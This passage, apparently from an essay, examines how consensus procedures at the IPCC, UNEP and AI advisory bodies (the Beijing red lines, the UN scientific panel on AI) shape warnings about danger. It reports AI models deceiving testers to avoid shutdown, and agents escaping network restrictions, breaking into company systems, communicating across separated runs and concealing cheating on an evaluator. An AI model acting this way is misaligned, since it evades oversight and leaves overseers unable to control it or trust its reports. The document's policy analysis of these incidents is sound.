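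A majority treaty on autonomous weapons would leave the United States and Russia, and possibly China, India and Israel, free to develop and use weapons that its members had given up. Countries that expect to fight one of these states would hesitate to join. But the consensus process does not bind these states now either, so a majority treaty should be compared with an open-ended mandate rather than with a universal ban that nobody has been able to negotiate.

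The treaty's effect would depend on whether its members could trust each other and influence outsiders. Inspectors could watch soldiers destroy a stockpile of landmines, but an army that gave up autonomous attacks might keep the same drones and change only their software, which it could later change back.

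## How does IPCC approval change statements about danger?

At the Geneva weapons talks, government delegates wrote the text themselves, but at the IPCC, scientists write a report on climate change and then go through its summary with government delegates sentence by sentence. The panel has worked this way for more than three decades, so researchers can compare drafts with final versions over several reports. The summaries usually get longer between the last draft and the final text, even on sensitive subjects. When governments cannot agree on a passage, they tend to delete it, but readers can usually still find the material in the full report's chapters.

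### How a summary gets approved

Each IPCC assessment has three main volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (reducing emissions). In its rules of procedure, the IPCC (2013) lays down the same path for each:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected bureau of the working group responsible for the volume picks the authors.
2. The authors draft the chapters from published research. Experts comment on the first draft, then governments and experts comment on the second.
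3. The working group's co-chairs, who are scientists, take charge of drafting a short summary for policymakers.
4. Governments send written comments on the summary, and the authors revise it.
5. Delegates meet the authors in a plenary session, discuss every line of the summary and approve it by consensus.

Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. The lead authors remain responsible for the content. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, however, authors may still have to change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must identify such changes in writing.

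Scientists still do the drafting in the plenary. When delegates raise objections, the co-chairs and authors answer them or propose new wording on the spot. The rules require governments to consult the lead authors on whether the summary is fully consistent with the chapters. This doesn't give the authors a formal veto, but in practice they can refuse a sentence that contradicts their findings, because governments have to agree that the summary matches the chapters.

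This check works much better against false statements than against omissions. If a delegate wants the summary to give a lower estimate of sea level rise than the chapter does, the authors can point to the chapter, but dropping the estimate altogether wouldn't contradict the chapter.

Short notice also limits what small delegations can do. The IPCC's principles call for major documents to be available at least four weeks before a session, but according to *Politics of Approval*, governments often receive the final draft of the summary a day or even an hour before the meeting opens. Unlike a ministry with a large climate staff, a lone delegate probably cannot check it overnight.

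The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) require governments to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail to agree on a report, they must explain their differing views and, if anyone asks, record them. Scientific differences go in the report, and policy differences go in the record of the session. The IPCC (2024) also requires review editors to make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains in the chapters. A government can therefore register an objection without blocking the text. Delegations mostly keep bargaining instead, because a summary that every government has approved is harder for any of them to disown.

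### Who decides what is dangerous?

The 1992 UN climate convention commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). Article 2 uses the word without defining it. Scientists can estimate how many coral reefs will die at a given temperature, but they cannot work out from that estimate how many dead reefs are too many.

*Policy Relevance and Neutrality* quotes the IPCC's description of its work as "never policy-prescriptive". Under the panel's principles, authors should stay neutral on policy but may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. According to INGSA (2023), a network on scientific advice to governments, the panel has discussed what "dangerous" might mean while staying within those limits. An author may write that a certain amount of emissions would probably carry warming past 2°C, but not that governments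 must stay below 2°C.

The carbon budget shows how close a neutral statement can come to setting a limit. The IPCC's 2013 physical science summary reported that total carbon dioxide emissions since the late nineteenth century would have to stay below about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming from that gas alone under 2°C. People had already emitted about 515 billion tonnes by 2011. Anyone who accepts the 2°C goal can calculate how much remains, and then has to ask which countries may emit it.

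*Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed this passage's reference to cumulative emissions, and that it was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. Critics complained that one figure put all the attention on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The IPCC authors had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared the supporting evidence in their chapter. The final text kept the budget and also gave a lower figure, about 790 billion tonnes, that allowed for the other gases.

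### What grew and what shrank

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared eight approved summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014 with the drafts that governments had received for written comment, counting the words, figures and tables in each. All eight summaries grew longer, by 17 to 53 percent. Their average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the earlier assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the later one.

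They also measured some of the passages that had caused the longest arguments.

| Passage | Draft (words) | Final (words) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature (2013) | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Apparent slowdown in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions (2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on Article 2, impacts summary (2014) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
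| Fundamental social and economic change (2014) | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| International cooperation (2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on Article 2, synthesis summary (2014) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

The researchers catalogued all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts and assigned each up to two purposes. IPCC authors had made 598 of them before the plenary in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the plenary. These were more often meant to increase policy relevance (15 percent of purposes, compared with 6 percent beforehand) or to add examples and concepts (15 percent compared with 8 percent), and less often to improve scientific rigour (10 percent compared with 18 percent).

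Two summaries lost far more text than the others, though both still ended up longer than their drafts. Writers deleted 47 words for every 100 they added to the 2007 summary on impacts, and 33 for every 100 they added to the 2014 summary on mitigation. For the other six summaries, the figure was between 7 and 17. Observers had described the plenaries for the two heavily cut summaries as unusually tense. Mach and colleagues point out that the tension may have caused the deletions, or heavily rewritten drafts may have caused the tension.

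The study is good evidence that governments do not simply strip an IPCC summary of its content, but it cannot settle whether they soften it. A word count cannot show whether a warning became clearer or more qualified. The passage on the apparent slowdown in warming, for instance, more than doubled in length, but a reader would have to compare the sentences to know whether it became more or less reassuring. The researchers also judged the purpose of each revision themselves, and one of them, Chris Field, was not neutral because he had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary they studied most closely. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling the approval process "a little jewel". His experience did, however, help the team to explain the changes.

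### The missing income groups

The heaviest cuts in the later assessment came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary on mitigation. The draft contained graphs that sorted countries by region or by World Bank income group. The graphs by income showed that emissions had grown especially fast in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Delegates could not agree on the graphs, and the final summary left out three whole figures and ten figure panels.

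The objection was mainly to the graph's political implications rather than the accuracy of its numbers. The 1992 convention puts most of the obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. A graph with four income groups suggests a different division, in which emerging economies might have to do more. Several developing countries did not want their opponents to have a scientific report supporting that division just before the negotiations on the 2015 Paris Agreement.

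They had a reasonable argument, because no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. Annual emissions make China look most responsible, while total emissions since the industrial revolution make the United States and Europe look more responsible. Emissions per person and emissions from the goods each country consumes produce other rankings. Navroz Dubash and two other IPCC authors wrote in the journal *Science* that year about the political implications of such choices. Mach and colleagues note that the three wanted scientists and governments to keep working out summaries together instead of shielding the scientists from politics.

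Delegates also cut the section on international cooperation by two thirds. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained publicly that governments had removed whatever made any one of them uncomfortable. When commentators used his complaint to attack the whole panel, he objected in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he had criticised the effect of approval on a single section of the summary, not the IPCC's reports as a whole.

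Readers could still find each income group's emissions in the chapters and the longer technical summary, which governments had accepted without negotiating every line. The cuts concerned who was responsible for emissions and how countries should cooperate, rather than how bad warming would be. Although governments could not agree on how to group countries, they approved the summary's alarming forecast that, without further efforts, the average temperature would probably rise by 3.7 to 4.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100.

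### The burning embers

A diagram known as the "burning embers" dealt more directly with danger. It first appeared in the 2001 assessment as a row of five vertical bars beside a temperature scale. Each bar stood for one reason for concern:

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm between regions
- total damage worldwide
- large, abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

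As the temperature rose, the colour of each bar changed from white through yellow to red. No line across the bars marked where danger began, so a reader who cared most about coral reefs could place it at a lower temperature than one who cared most about total economic damage.

Scientists updated their judgments for the 2007 assessment, but the panel did not publish a new version of the diagram. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who helped create it, later blamed objections from a few governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Some scientists also had doubts, because the colour changes were based on expert judgment rather than calculation, and a deep red bar can seem more exact than the evidence behind it. Schneider had a stake in the dispute, much as Metzinger did in the HLEG, so his account does not prove that governments alone kept the diagram out.

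The 2007 synthesis summary kept the conclusion behind the diagram, stating that the five reasons for concern were stronger than in 2001. Policymakers therefore learned that the danger had grown, but they had no diagram showing the temperatures at which it had grown.

In 2009 Schneider and others, led by Joel Smith, published an updated diagram in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They needed approval from the journal's reviewers but not from any government. In the new version, the bars turned yellow and red at lower temperatures than in 2001. The IPCC brought the diagram back in its 2014 summary on impacts, adding purple for very high risk, and has used versions of it in later reports.

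The burning embers diagram returned in the box on Article 2 that grew by a third during approval. Later in 2014, at the plenary for the synthesis report, governments deleted another box on Article 2 but kept the embers in one of the summary's figures. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how the chairs manage a session. The different outcomes for the two boxes support this explanation, since the subject, the rules and most of the governments were the same.

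### Do scientists soften the text first?

Scientists may understate dangers in IPCC drafts before governments have a chance to weaken the wording. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, argued that climate scientists tend to choose the less alarming estimate. They reviewed comparisons of past forecasts with later observations and concluded that the IPCC had underestimated several important changes and had overestimated others less often. They attributed this to professional norms, under which scientists value restraint and scepticism and expect colleagues to criticise a dramatic claim more severely than a dull one.

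Their best-known example concerns ice sheets. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 its main projection for the end of the century was 18 to 59 centimetres. The upper end had fallen by a third, even though satellites had since shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica flowing faster into the sea. The IPCC had left out any future acceleration of that flow because the models it used could not simulate it. It disclosed this in the summary, adding that faster flow could raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres and that larger values were possible.

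Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this choice in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that the panel, wanting to agree on a number, had emphasised what the models could calculate and played down the possibility that mattered most to someone planning a sea wall. They wanted the panel to report the full range of expert opinion, including disagreements about unlikely but disastrous outcomes.

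A collection of forecasts that turned out too low does not establish the general bias the thesis claims unless somebody has looked just as hard for forecasts that were too high. One notorious example is a chapter of the 2007 assessment, which claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That error and others led to an independent review of the panel's procedures in 2010. The glacier claim resulted from poor checking of a weak source rather than from consensus, but it shows that IPCC authors can also overstate danger.

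Another objection is that leaving out a number nobody can calculate may be honest rather than timid. If the 2007 report had included a guess about the acceleration of the ice, critics could have accused the IPCC of inventing precision. In 2021 the IPCC found a better option than guessing or omission. It gave a likely range of sea-level rise for each emissions scenario, up to about one metre by 2100 in the highest, and added in the summary that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Governments kept that sentence when they approved the summary line by line, so consensus does not always remove the worst case.

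How cautious a scientist should be also depends on the consequences of each mistake. A sea wall that is higher than necessary wastes money, while one that is too low may lead to deaths. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* separates the question of whether consensus is a sound way to reach knowledge from the question of whether it is politically desirable. For example, a single agreed range may persuade ministers to act but still mislead an engineer about the risk of disaster.

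If scientists leave frightening but uncertain outcomes out of the first draft, comparing drafts won't reveal the omission. The same is true of a prohibition that nobody dares to propose.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a similar procedure for its Global Environment Outlook. In October 2025, governments met for five days to approve a summary of the seventh edition but could not agree on one. Taipei Times (2025) attributed the failure to sharp divisions and reported that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report, told the BBC that the United States had not attended the meeting and joined by teleconference only at the very end, to say that it could not agree with most of the report. His remarks are quoted in *EXPOSED*, an article by the campaign group Power Shift Africa.

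UNEP published the full report in December without a summary, for the first time since the series began in 1997. The scientists had refused to change their findings to get an agreement, so they kept every warning but lost the governments' endorsement. That loss had an effect within days. Delegates at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on how to refer to the report and left it out of their decision on UNEP's strategy, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The ministers' declaration did welcome the report's launch.

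Since 2024, governments have failed at six IPCC meetings in a row to decide when to publish the three volumes of the seventh assessment. Many want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that will inform the next national targets. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of a schedule that would publish the volumes on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake.

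Their stated reason is that developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports. This may be sincere, since short deadlines do favour large delegations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) noted that governments on both sides said they wanted to include developing countries better. But a late report would also leave negotiators in 2028 without an up-to-date official account of the harm and the remedies. A government can therefore keep a warning from informing a decision by delaying the report, even if the warning stays in the text.

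At Addis Ababa in October 2026, IPCC delegates narrowed seven proposed schedules for the three report volumes to four before the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four. Two would deliver all three volumes between April and October 2028, one would delay the mitigation volume until February 2029, and one would delay both the impacts and mitigation volumes until 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the faster schedules would have only the physical science volume ready by then, though the other two volumes would appear before the closing summit.

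Governments had also failed to agree on a budget, which put the panel's work in 2027 at risk. They agreed on one at an online session in early December but deferred the schedule to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called this "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

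The panel has no easy way out of such a deadlock. For a March 2026 review of its rules, the IPCC (2026) collected comments from members of its Bureau, the elected group that advises the governments. Şiir Kılkış asked for a plan in case a plenary cannot agree on a summary, and called the lack of one a "void" in the procedures. Under the IPCC's principles, governments should then record their differences, but the principles don't cover what happens to the unapproved text. Vautard and France's representative wanted schedules to be decided in a separate way. Saudi Arabia's representative and another Bureau member, Malak Nory, replied that "consensus is a red line", meaning they would not negotiate about the rule. They added that it was not the Bureau's place to raise it.

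Nory also proposed that governments approve nothing unless at least half of the panel's members are present. Approval sessions often overrun, and delegates from poorer countries may have to leave for their flights before the end. The proposal would stop a small group of mostly rich countries from settling the last paragraphs without them. It would also give opponents of a summary another way to block it, by staying away. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reported that governments put off the whole review to later sessions.

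### Leaving the limit to politics

The IPCC has never told governments how much warming to allow. Governments chose the 2°C goal in 2010, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. Keating notes that the 2013–2014 assessment has been credited with informing that decision. Governments then asked the panel what difference the half degree would make. The panel reported in 2018 that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C.

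This division of labour makes strong statements about danger easier to approve. A government that opposes a limit can still accept a sentence about coral reefs, because the sentence does not oblige it to do anything. The HLEG had to do both jobs, so its members could not agree that citizen scoring was harmful without also considering whether to forbid it. Those who feared a prohibition therefore had a reason to dispute the harm.

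The drawback is that somebody else has to write the prohibition. An AI panel run like the IPCC could report that a model helps untrained people make a pathogen, and how often its safeguards fail, but it could not recommend a ban. The UN's new scientific panel on AI works under the same restriction. If governments then fail to agree on a limit, as happened in Geneva, the report by itself changes nothing.

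An advisory committee that is free to recommend bans could still borrow the IPCC's two layers of text, signed chapters and an agreed summary. Had the HLEG published Metzinger and Bergmann's list of red lines as a signed chapter, members who objected could have kept the prohibitions out of the summary but not out of the public record. Legislators could then have read the original proposals when writing the AI Act. Most would probably have read only the summary, which is also the part of an IPCC report that carries the most weight with governments. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that it carries this weight because governments that approve the summary come to regard its contents as partly their own.

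## Do panels of scientists set firmer limits for AI?

The UN's scientific panel on AI does not recommend bans, but both of its co-chairs have called for red lines elsewhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed a list of five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced an international appeal for red lines at the UN in September 2025. Both calls came from groups that chose their own members and subject, whereas governments wrote the UN panel's mandate. Since the same people produce different texts in the two settings, scientists' opinions alone cannot explain how firm a text is.

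### The Beijing list

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Bengio convened the first in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Participants met at Ditchley Park in England and recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. They did not list any red lines.

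They did so at the next meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. About two dozen people signed the statement, including the four conveners and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, signed too. The meeting had no official mandate or fixed membership. Those who agreed with the text signed it, and the organisers published it as a consensus statement. They published no drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked for weaker wording.

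| Red line | What no AI system should do | Wording that leaves room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself | "Without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power-seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | Make people better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" |
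| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out harmful attacks on its own | "Serious" financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

The limit on replication is a prohibition that human approval lifts. The other limits have no such exception, but a regulator would have to decide how much help with a weapon is substantial, or how much influence is undue. A developer could argue that a model with effective safeguards gives nobody substantial help with weapons. In practice, the weapons limit might then work much like a company's capability threshold, although the signatories did not want companies to judge their own compliance.

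Despite these gaps, the list sets firmer limits on capabilities than anything the HLEG published. The EU's Code of Practice covers several of the same dangers, but it lets companies proceed if they find the risks acceptable.

Later meetings moved towards enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, participants proposed that governments prepare jointly for AI emergencies. If a model's capabilities exceeded set thresholds, they also wanted its developer to show with high confidence that it was safe before deploying it. This requirement is a condition on the five-step scale. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants returned to red lines and asked for specific, verifiable ones that considered both what a system can do and what it tends to do. For example, a model might be able to copy itself but never try.

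The Venice and Beijing statements were separate documents, so the difference between them does not count as softening. The participants may have concluded that a list of prohibitions would be of little use until governments had a way to check compliance.

### An appeal without a list

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines with robust enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley ran it. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

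The appeal did not specify the red lines, but its organisers separately suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning its use for mass surveillance. A signatory could therefore support the appeal without accepting every example.

Experts discussed more detailed proposals at workshops connected with the campaign. The Future Society's report on the Athens 2025 discussions states that its proposals did not have full consensus, so even people willing to spend time designing red lines did not all agree on what to forbid. If the organisers had made the Global Call as specific as the workshop proposals, they would probably have lost some signatures.

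### Did the organisers simply invite people who agreed?

The choice of participants can easily produce a unanimous text. Suppose 80 percent of AI researchers would support a particular list of red lines. If an organiser picked 24 of them at random, the chance that all 24 would support it would be about one in 200. If the organiser instead picked from a group in which 99 percent supported the list, the chance would be nearly four in five. These figures leave out discussion, which can change people's minds or the text, but they show why a unanimous statement by invited participants is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

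Most people who signed the Beijing statement already accepted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Researchers who consider that fear exaggerated had little reason to attend a meeting about preventing one, and their absence did the organisers no harm. A member of the HLEG could threaten to embarrass the Commission by leaving, but the organisers of a private statement can publish it without an objector's name.

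The signatories did differ in other ways. They came from rival countries, and a few ran or worked for companies that might have to obey the limits. Zhang Peng's signature is evidence that a company executive can accept categorical wording, but only weak evidence that his company would accept a law, since signing imposed no legal duty on him.

The choice of subject probably mattered as much as the choice of people. All five Beijing red lines concern what AI systems can do or how they behave, and no government had much reason to defend an AI that deceives its own makers. The signatories left out mass surveillance, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, subjects on which Chinese and Western participants might have had to criticise their own governments. The HLEG and the UN weapons negotiators could not avoid these subjects as easily.

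The Beijing statement shows that scientists from rival countries can write firm limits together, but not that scientists generally would. A fairer test would give the same list to two groups of scientists, one invited by the organisers and one chosen at random from the field.

### A safety report with room for dissent

Governments first gave Bengio a formal role in November 2023, when Britain announced at its AI Safety Summit that he would chair the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

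Bengio and the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. An advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gives Bengio comments, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The panel's procedures call for members to work together toward consensus. If differences remain, the report can note dissenting views, but a nominee cannot block publication. The writers must also explain where and why experts outside the project disagree.

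One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used that right in the interim edition. He was concerned that the report's language could make humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. Because the rules let Bengio print the objection, he could keep the wording without giving readers the false impression that everyone agreed.

The 2025 and 2026 editions have no comparable section on nominees' dissent. That could mean the nominees were satisfied, the writers resolved their objections during drafting, or nobody wanted to object publicly. A government can also express disagreement by withholding its support. The United States was one of more than 30 countries that mandated the 2025 edition, according to the UK government, but it declined to back the 2026 edition.

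None of this tested whether the rules could protect a prohibition. The UK government says the 2025 edition, the work of 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations, so a nominee whose government opposed banning a dangerous capability would have had no ban to object to.

### Who sits on the UN panel?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The following February, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms from a list drawn up by Secretary-General António Guterres. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule, the American objection could have stopped the appointments.

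The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and from fields that include ethics and policy as well as computer science. One member is Mark Coeckelbergh, who called the ethicists in the HLEG a fig leaf.

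Unlike the EU's Scientific Panel, the UN panel admits company employees. Its members include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of the software company Salesforce. An early draft of the resolution required experts to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, but not to give up their jobs. A promise to ignore instructions may not be enough to keep members impartial, because an employee can know what would please an employer without being told.

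The panel adopts its reports by "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do at the IPCC, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. A secretariat coordinated by the UN's digital technology office helps the panel, but its editors answer to the panel on content.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons. The panel must also produce reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it.

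### What the UN panel wrote in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. Members had first met in March and held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day in-person plenary. Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half.

In its report, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, would follow instructions. It noted evidence that some agents already violate instructions and that models had deceived people in tests to avoid being shut down. It also noted that developers set their own thresholds for restricting dangerous models, without standard tests or outside verification. But the panel did not propose prohibiting any use or capability, including those on the Beijing list.

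The panel came closest to a red line in a passage on AI agents. It wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". In context, those words state the purpose of better supervision, though on their own they could be read as a ban. The panel did not define which systems have that potential or ask governments to forbid them. The passage therefore ranks between a concern and a condition on the five-step scale.

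The panel did oppose one ban, arguing that barring minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. It preferred stricter testing and legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. There are good arguments for that view, but they concern what governments should do as well as what researchers have found. The report therefore contains at least one policy judgment, even though the panel's mandate forbids recommendations.

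A single example cannot show that the panel is biased against prohibitions. Still, the report contains no equivalent recommendation supporting a ban for minors, and readers cannot tell whether anyone on the panel thought one was justified.

### The floor of concern

At the launch, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript of the briefing, she said that 40 scientists from different backgrounds do not drift towards the most alarming claim when they have to agree, and that the findings were the minimum everyone accepted.

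Her description resembles the lowest common denominator that critics of consensus expect, but it does not quite match the panel's written rule, which does not require members to endorse every sentence. Some findings may go further than a few members would like or be weaker than most would have written. The panel reports disagreements among experts in general terms but does not identify which of its own members disagree.

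Reporters at the briefing kept asking for recommendations. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science of climate change without getting governments to do enough about it.

Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and cited the disputes over IPCC summaries as an example. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

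Their defence is partly convincing, because governments have less reason to dispute a finding that isn't tied to a ban, as with the IPCC's findings on coral reefs. The panel would also lose credibility if its recommendations merely reflected the political preferences of its appointees.

But an assessment of danger always involves some preferences. The panel chose which harms to study and which to call pressing. When a reporter asked about urgency, Ressa went beyond the findings and pointed to independent testing, national safety institutes and incident reporting. A strict rule against recommendations may therefore exclude clear prohibitions, because everyone recognises them as policy, but let through milder advice that reads like part of the science.

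Members can still campaign outside the panel, as Bengio pointed out. He and Ressa have done so, which lets them support red lines without asking 39 colleagues to agree. Their campaigning also gives governments that oppose red lines a reason to question the panel's neutrality, even if its reports never mention a ban.

### A brief on losing control

The panel's first short report on a single subject covered incidents between May and July 2026. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents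 advance* (2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its findings on 21 September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio identified three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that permits it. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not prove people could control more capable agents.

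The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI proposed no prohibition in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* either. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. According to the UN's page, the brief reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options for decision-makers "rather than issuing recommendations".

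The publicity was less restrained. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News then reported that the panel had called for stronger safeguards. Readers of that story would reasonably have thought the panel had made a recommendation.

Some of the agents' conduct, particularly the break-ins and the concealed cheating, resembled what the Beijing signatories had wanted to rule out. It is debatable whether the agents crossed the signatories' lines, which specified serious losses from cyberattacks and consistent deception about dangerous capabilities. The panel could describe the incident in detail but had no agreed standard for calling it a violation. With an agreed limit, it could also have reported how close the agents had come to it, much as the IPCC compares emissions with the 2°C goal.

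### Who is missing from the neutral wording?

A prohibition has to apply to someone, but Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's supposedly neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

Salvaggio compares four definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. It removed both terms in 2023. The EU's AI Act brought back "designed", but the UN panel dropped it again and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio sees this as a political choice, because a policymaker who starts from that description may ask what a system can do before asking who made it do so.

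The criticism of the definition is fair, but it applies less to the July report as a whole. The panel wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from systems of influence, a passage that Salvaggio also quotes. It criticised companies for designing their own safety tests and noted that 91 percent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector. A legislator who read past the definition would easily learn who makes the decisions.

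Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the model. They would rather hold companies liable for what their systems do, which would not require settling whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Dignum has reportedly objected to this emphasis before, when she threatened to withdraw from the HLEG over its passage on long-term risks.

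The panel wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access, and acknowledged in its press release that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It also discussed liability, but noted that courts would face hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay. These difficulties are real, but they could equally be a reason for lawmakers to write clearer liability rules.

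The Beijing signatories used firm wording, but they also made AI systems the subject of their prohibitions, so a lawmaker would still have to translate "no AI system should" into a duty for a developer, an owner or a user. The EU's Code of Practice is weaker on the five-step scale but clearer about who must act, because it commits named companies to stop if they find a risk unacceptable.

### The Oxford proposal

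The UN could have given governments more control over the text without letting any one of them block it. While governments were still negotiating the panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested how to do this. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, had also signed the Beijing statement.

The proposed committee would have 15 to 20 experts, who would write the annual report and, as a norm, include every credible position. Current employees of companies and governments could not join, nor could consultants who earned substantial sums from them. Companies would instead advise through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. One working group would suggest possible thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

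A council of 40 governments would then review the report. It could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, or 27 votes. Any government could add a footnote recording its dissent. Industry representatives could also add footnotes, but only if their own council agreed unanimously, which would stop one large developer from speaking for the rest.

These rules would protect an unwelcome finding better than line-by-line consensus does. If one government disliked a sentence about self-copying models, it could get a footnote but would need the support of 26 others to remove the sentence. But the council would also have to approve the whole report, by two thirds if it could not reach consensus, so fourteen governments acting together could withhold approval and demand changes in return.

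Morse and colleagues accepted some political interference because they expected governments to pay more attention to a report those governments had helped approve. The General Assembly, by contrast, appointed the UN panel's scientists but did not create a council of governments to amend or approve their reports. As a result, governments cannot delete the panel's warnings, but they have not committed themselves to those warnings either.

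### What happened to red lines in Geneva?

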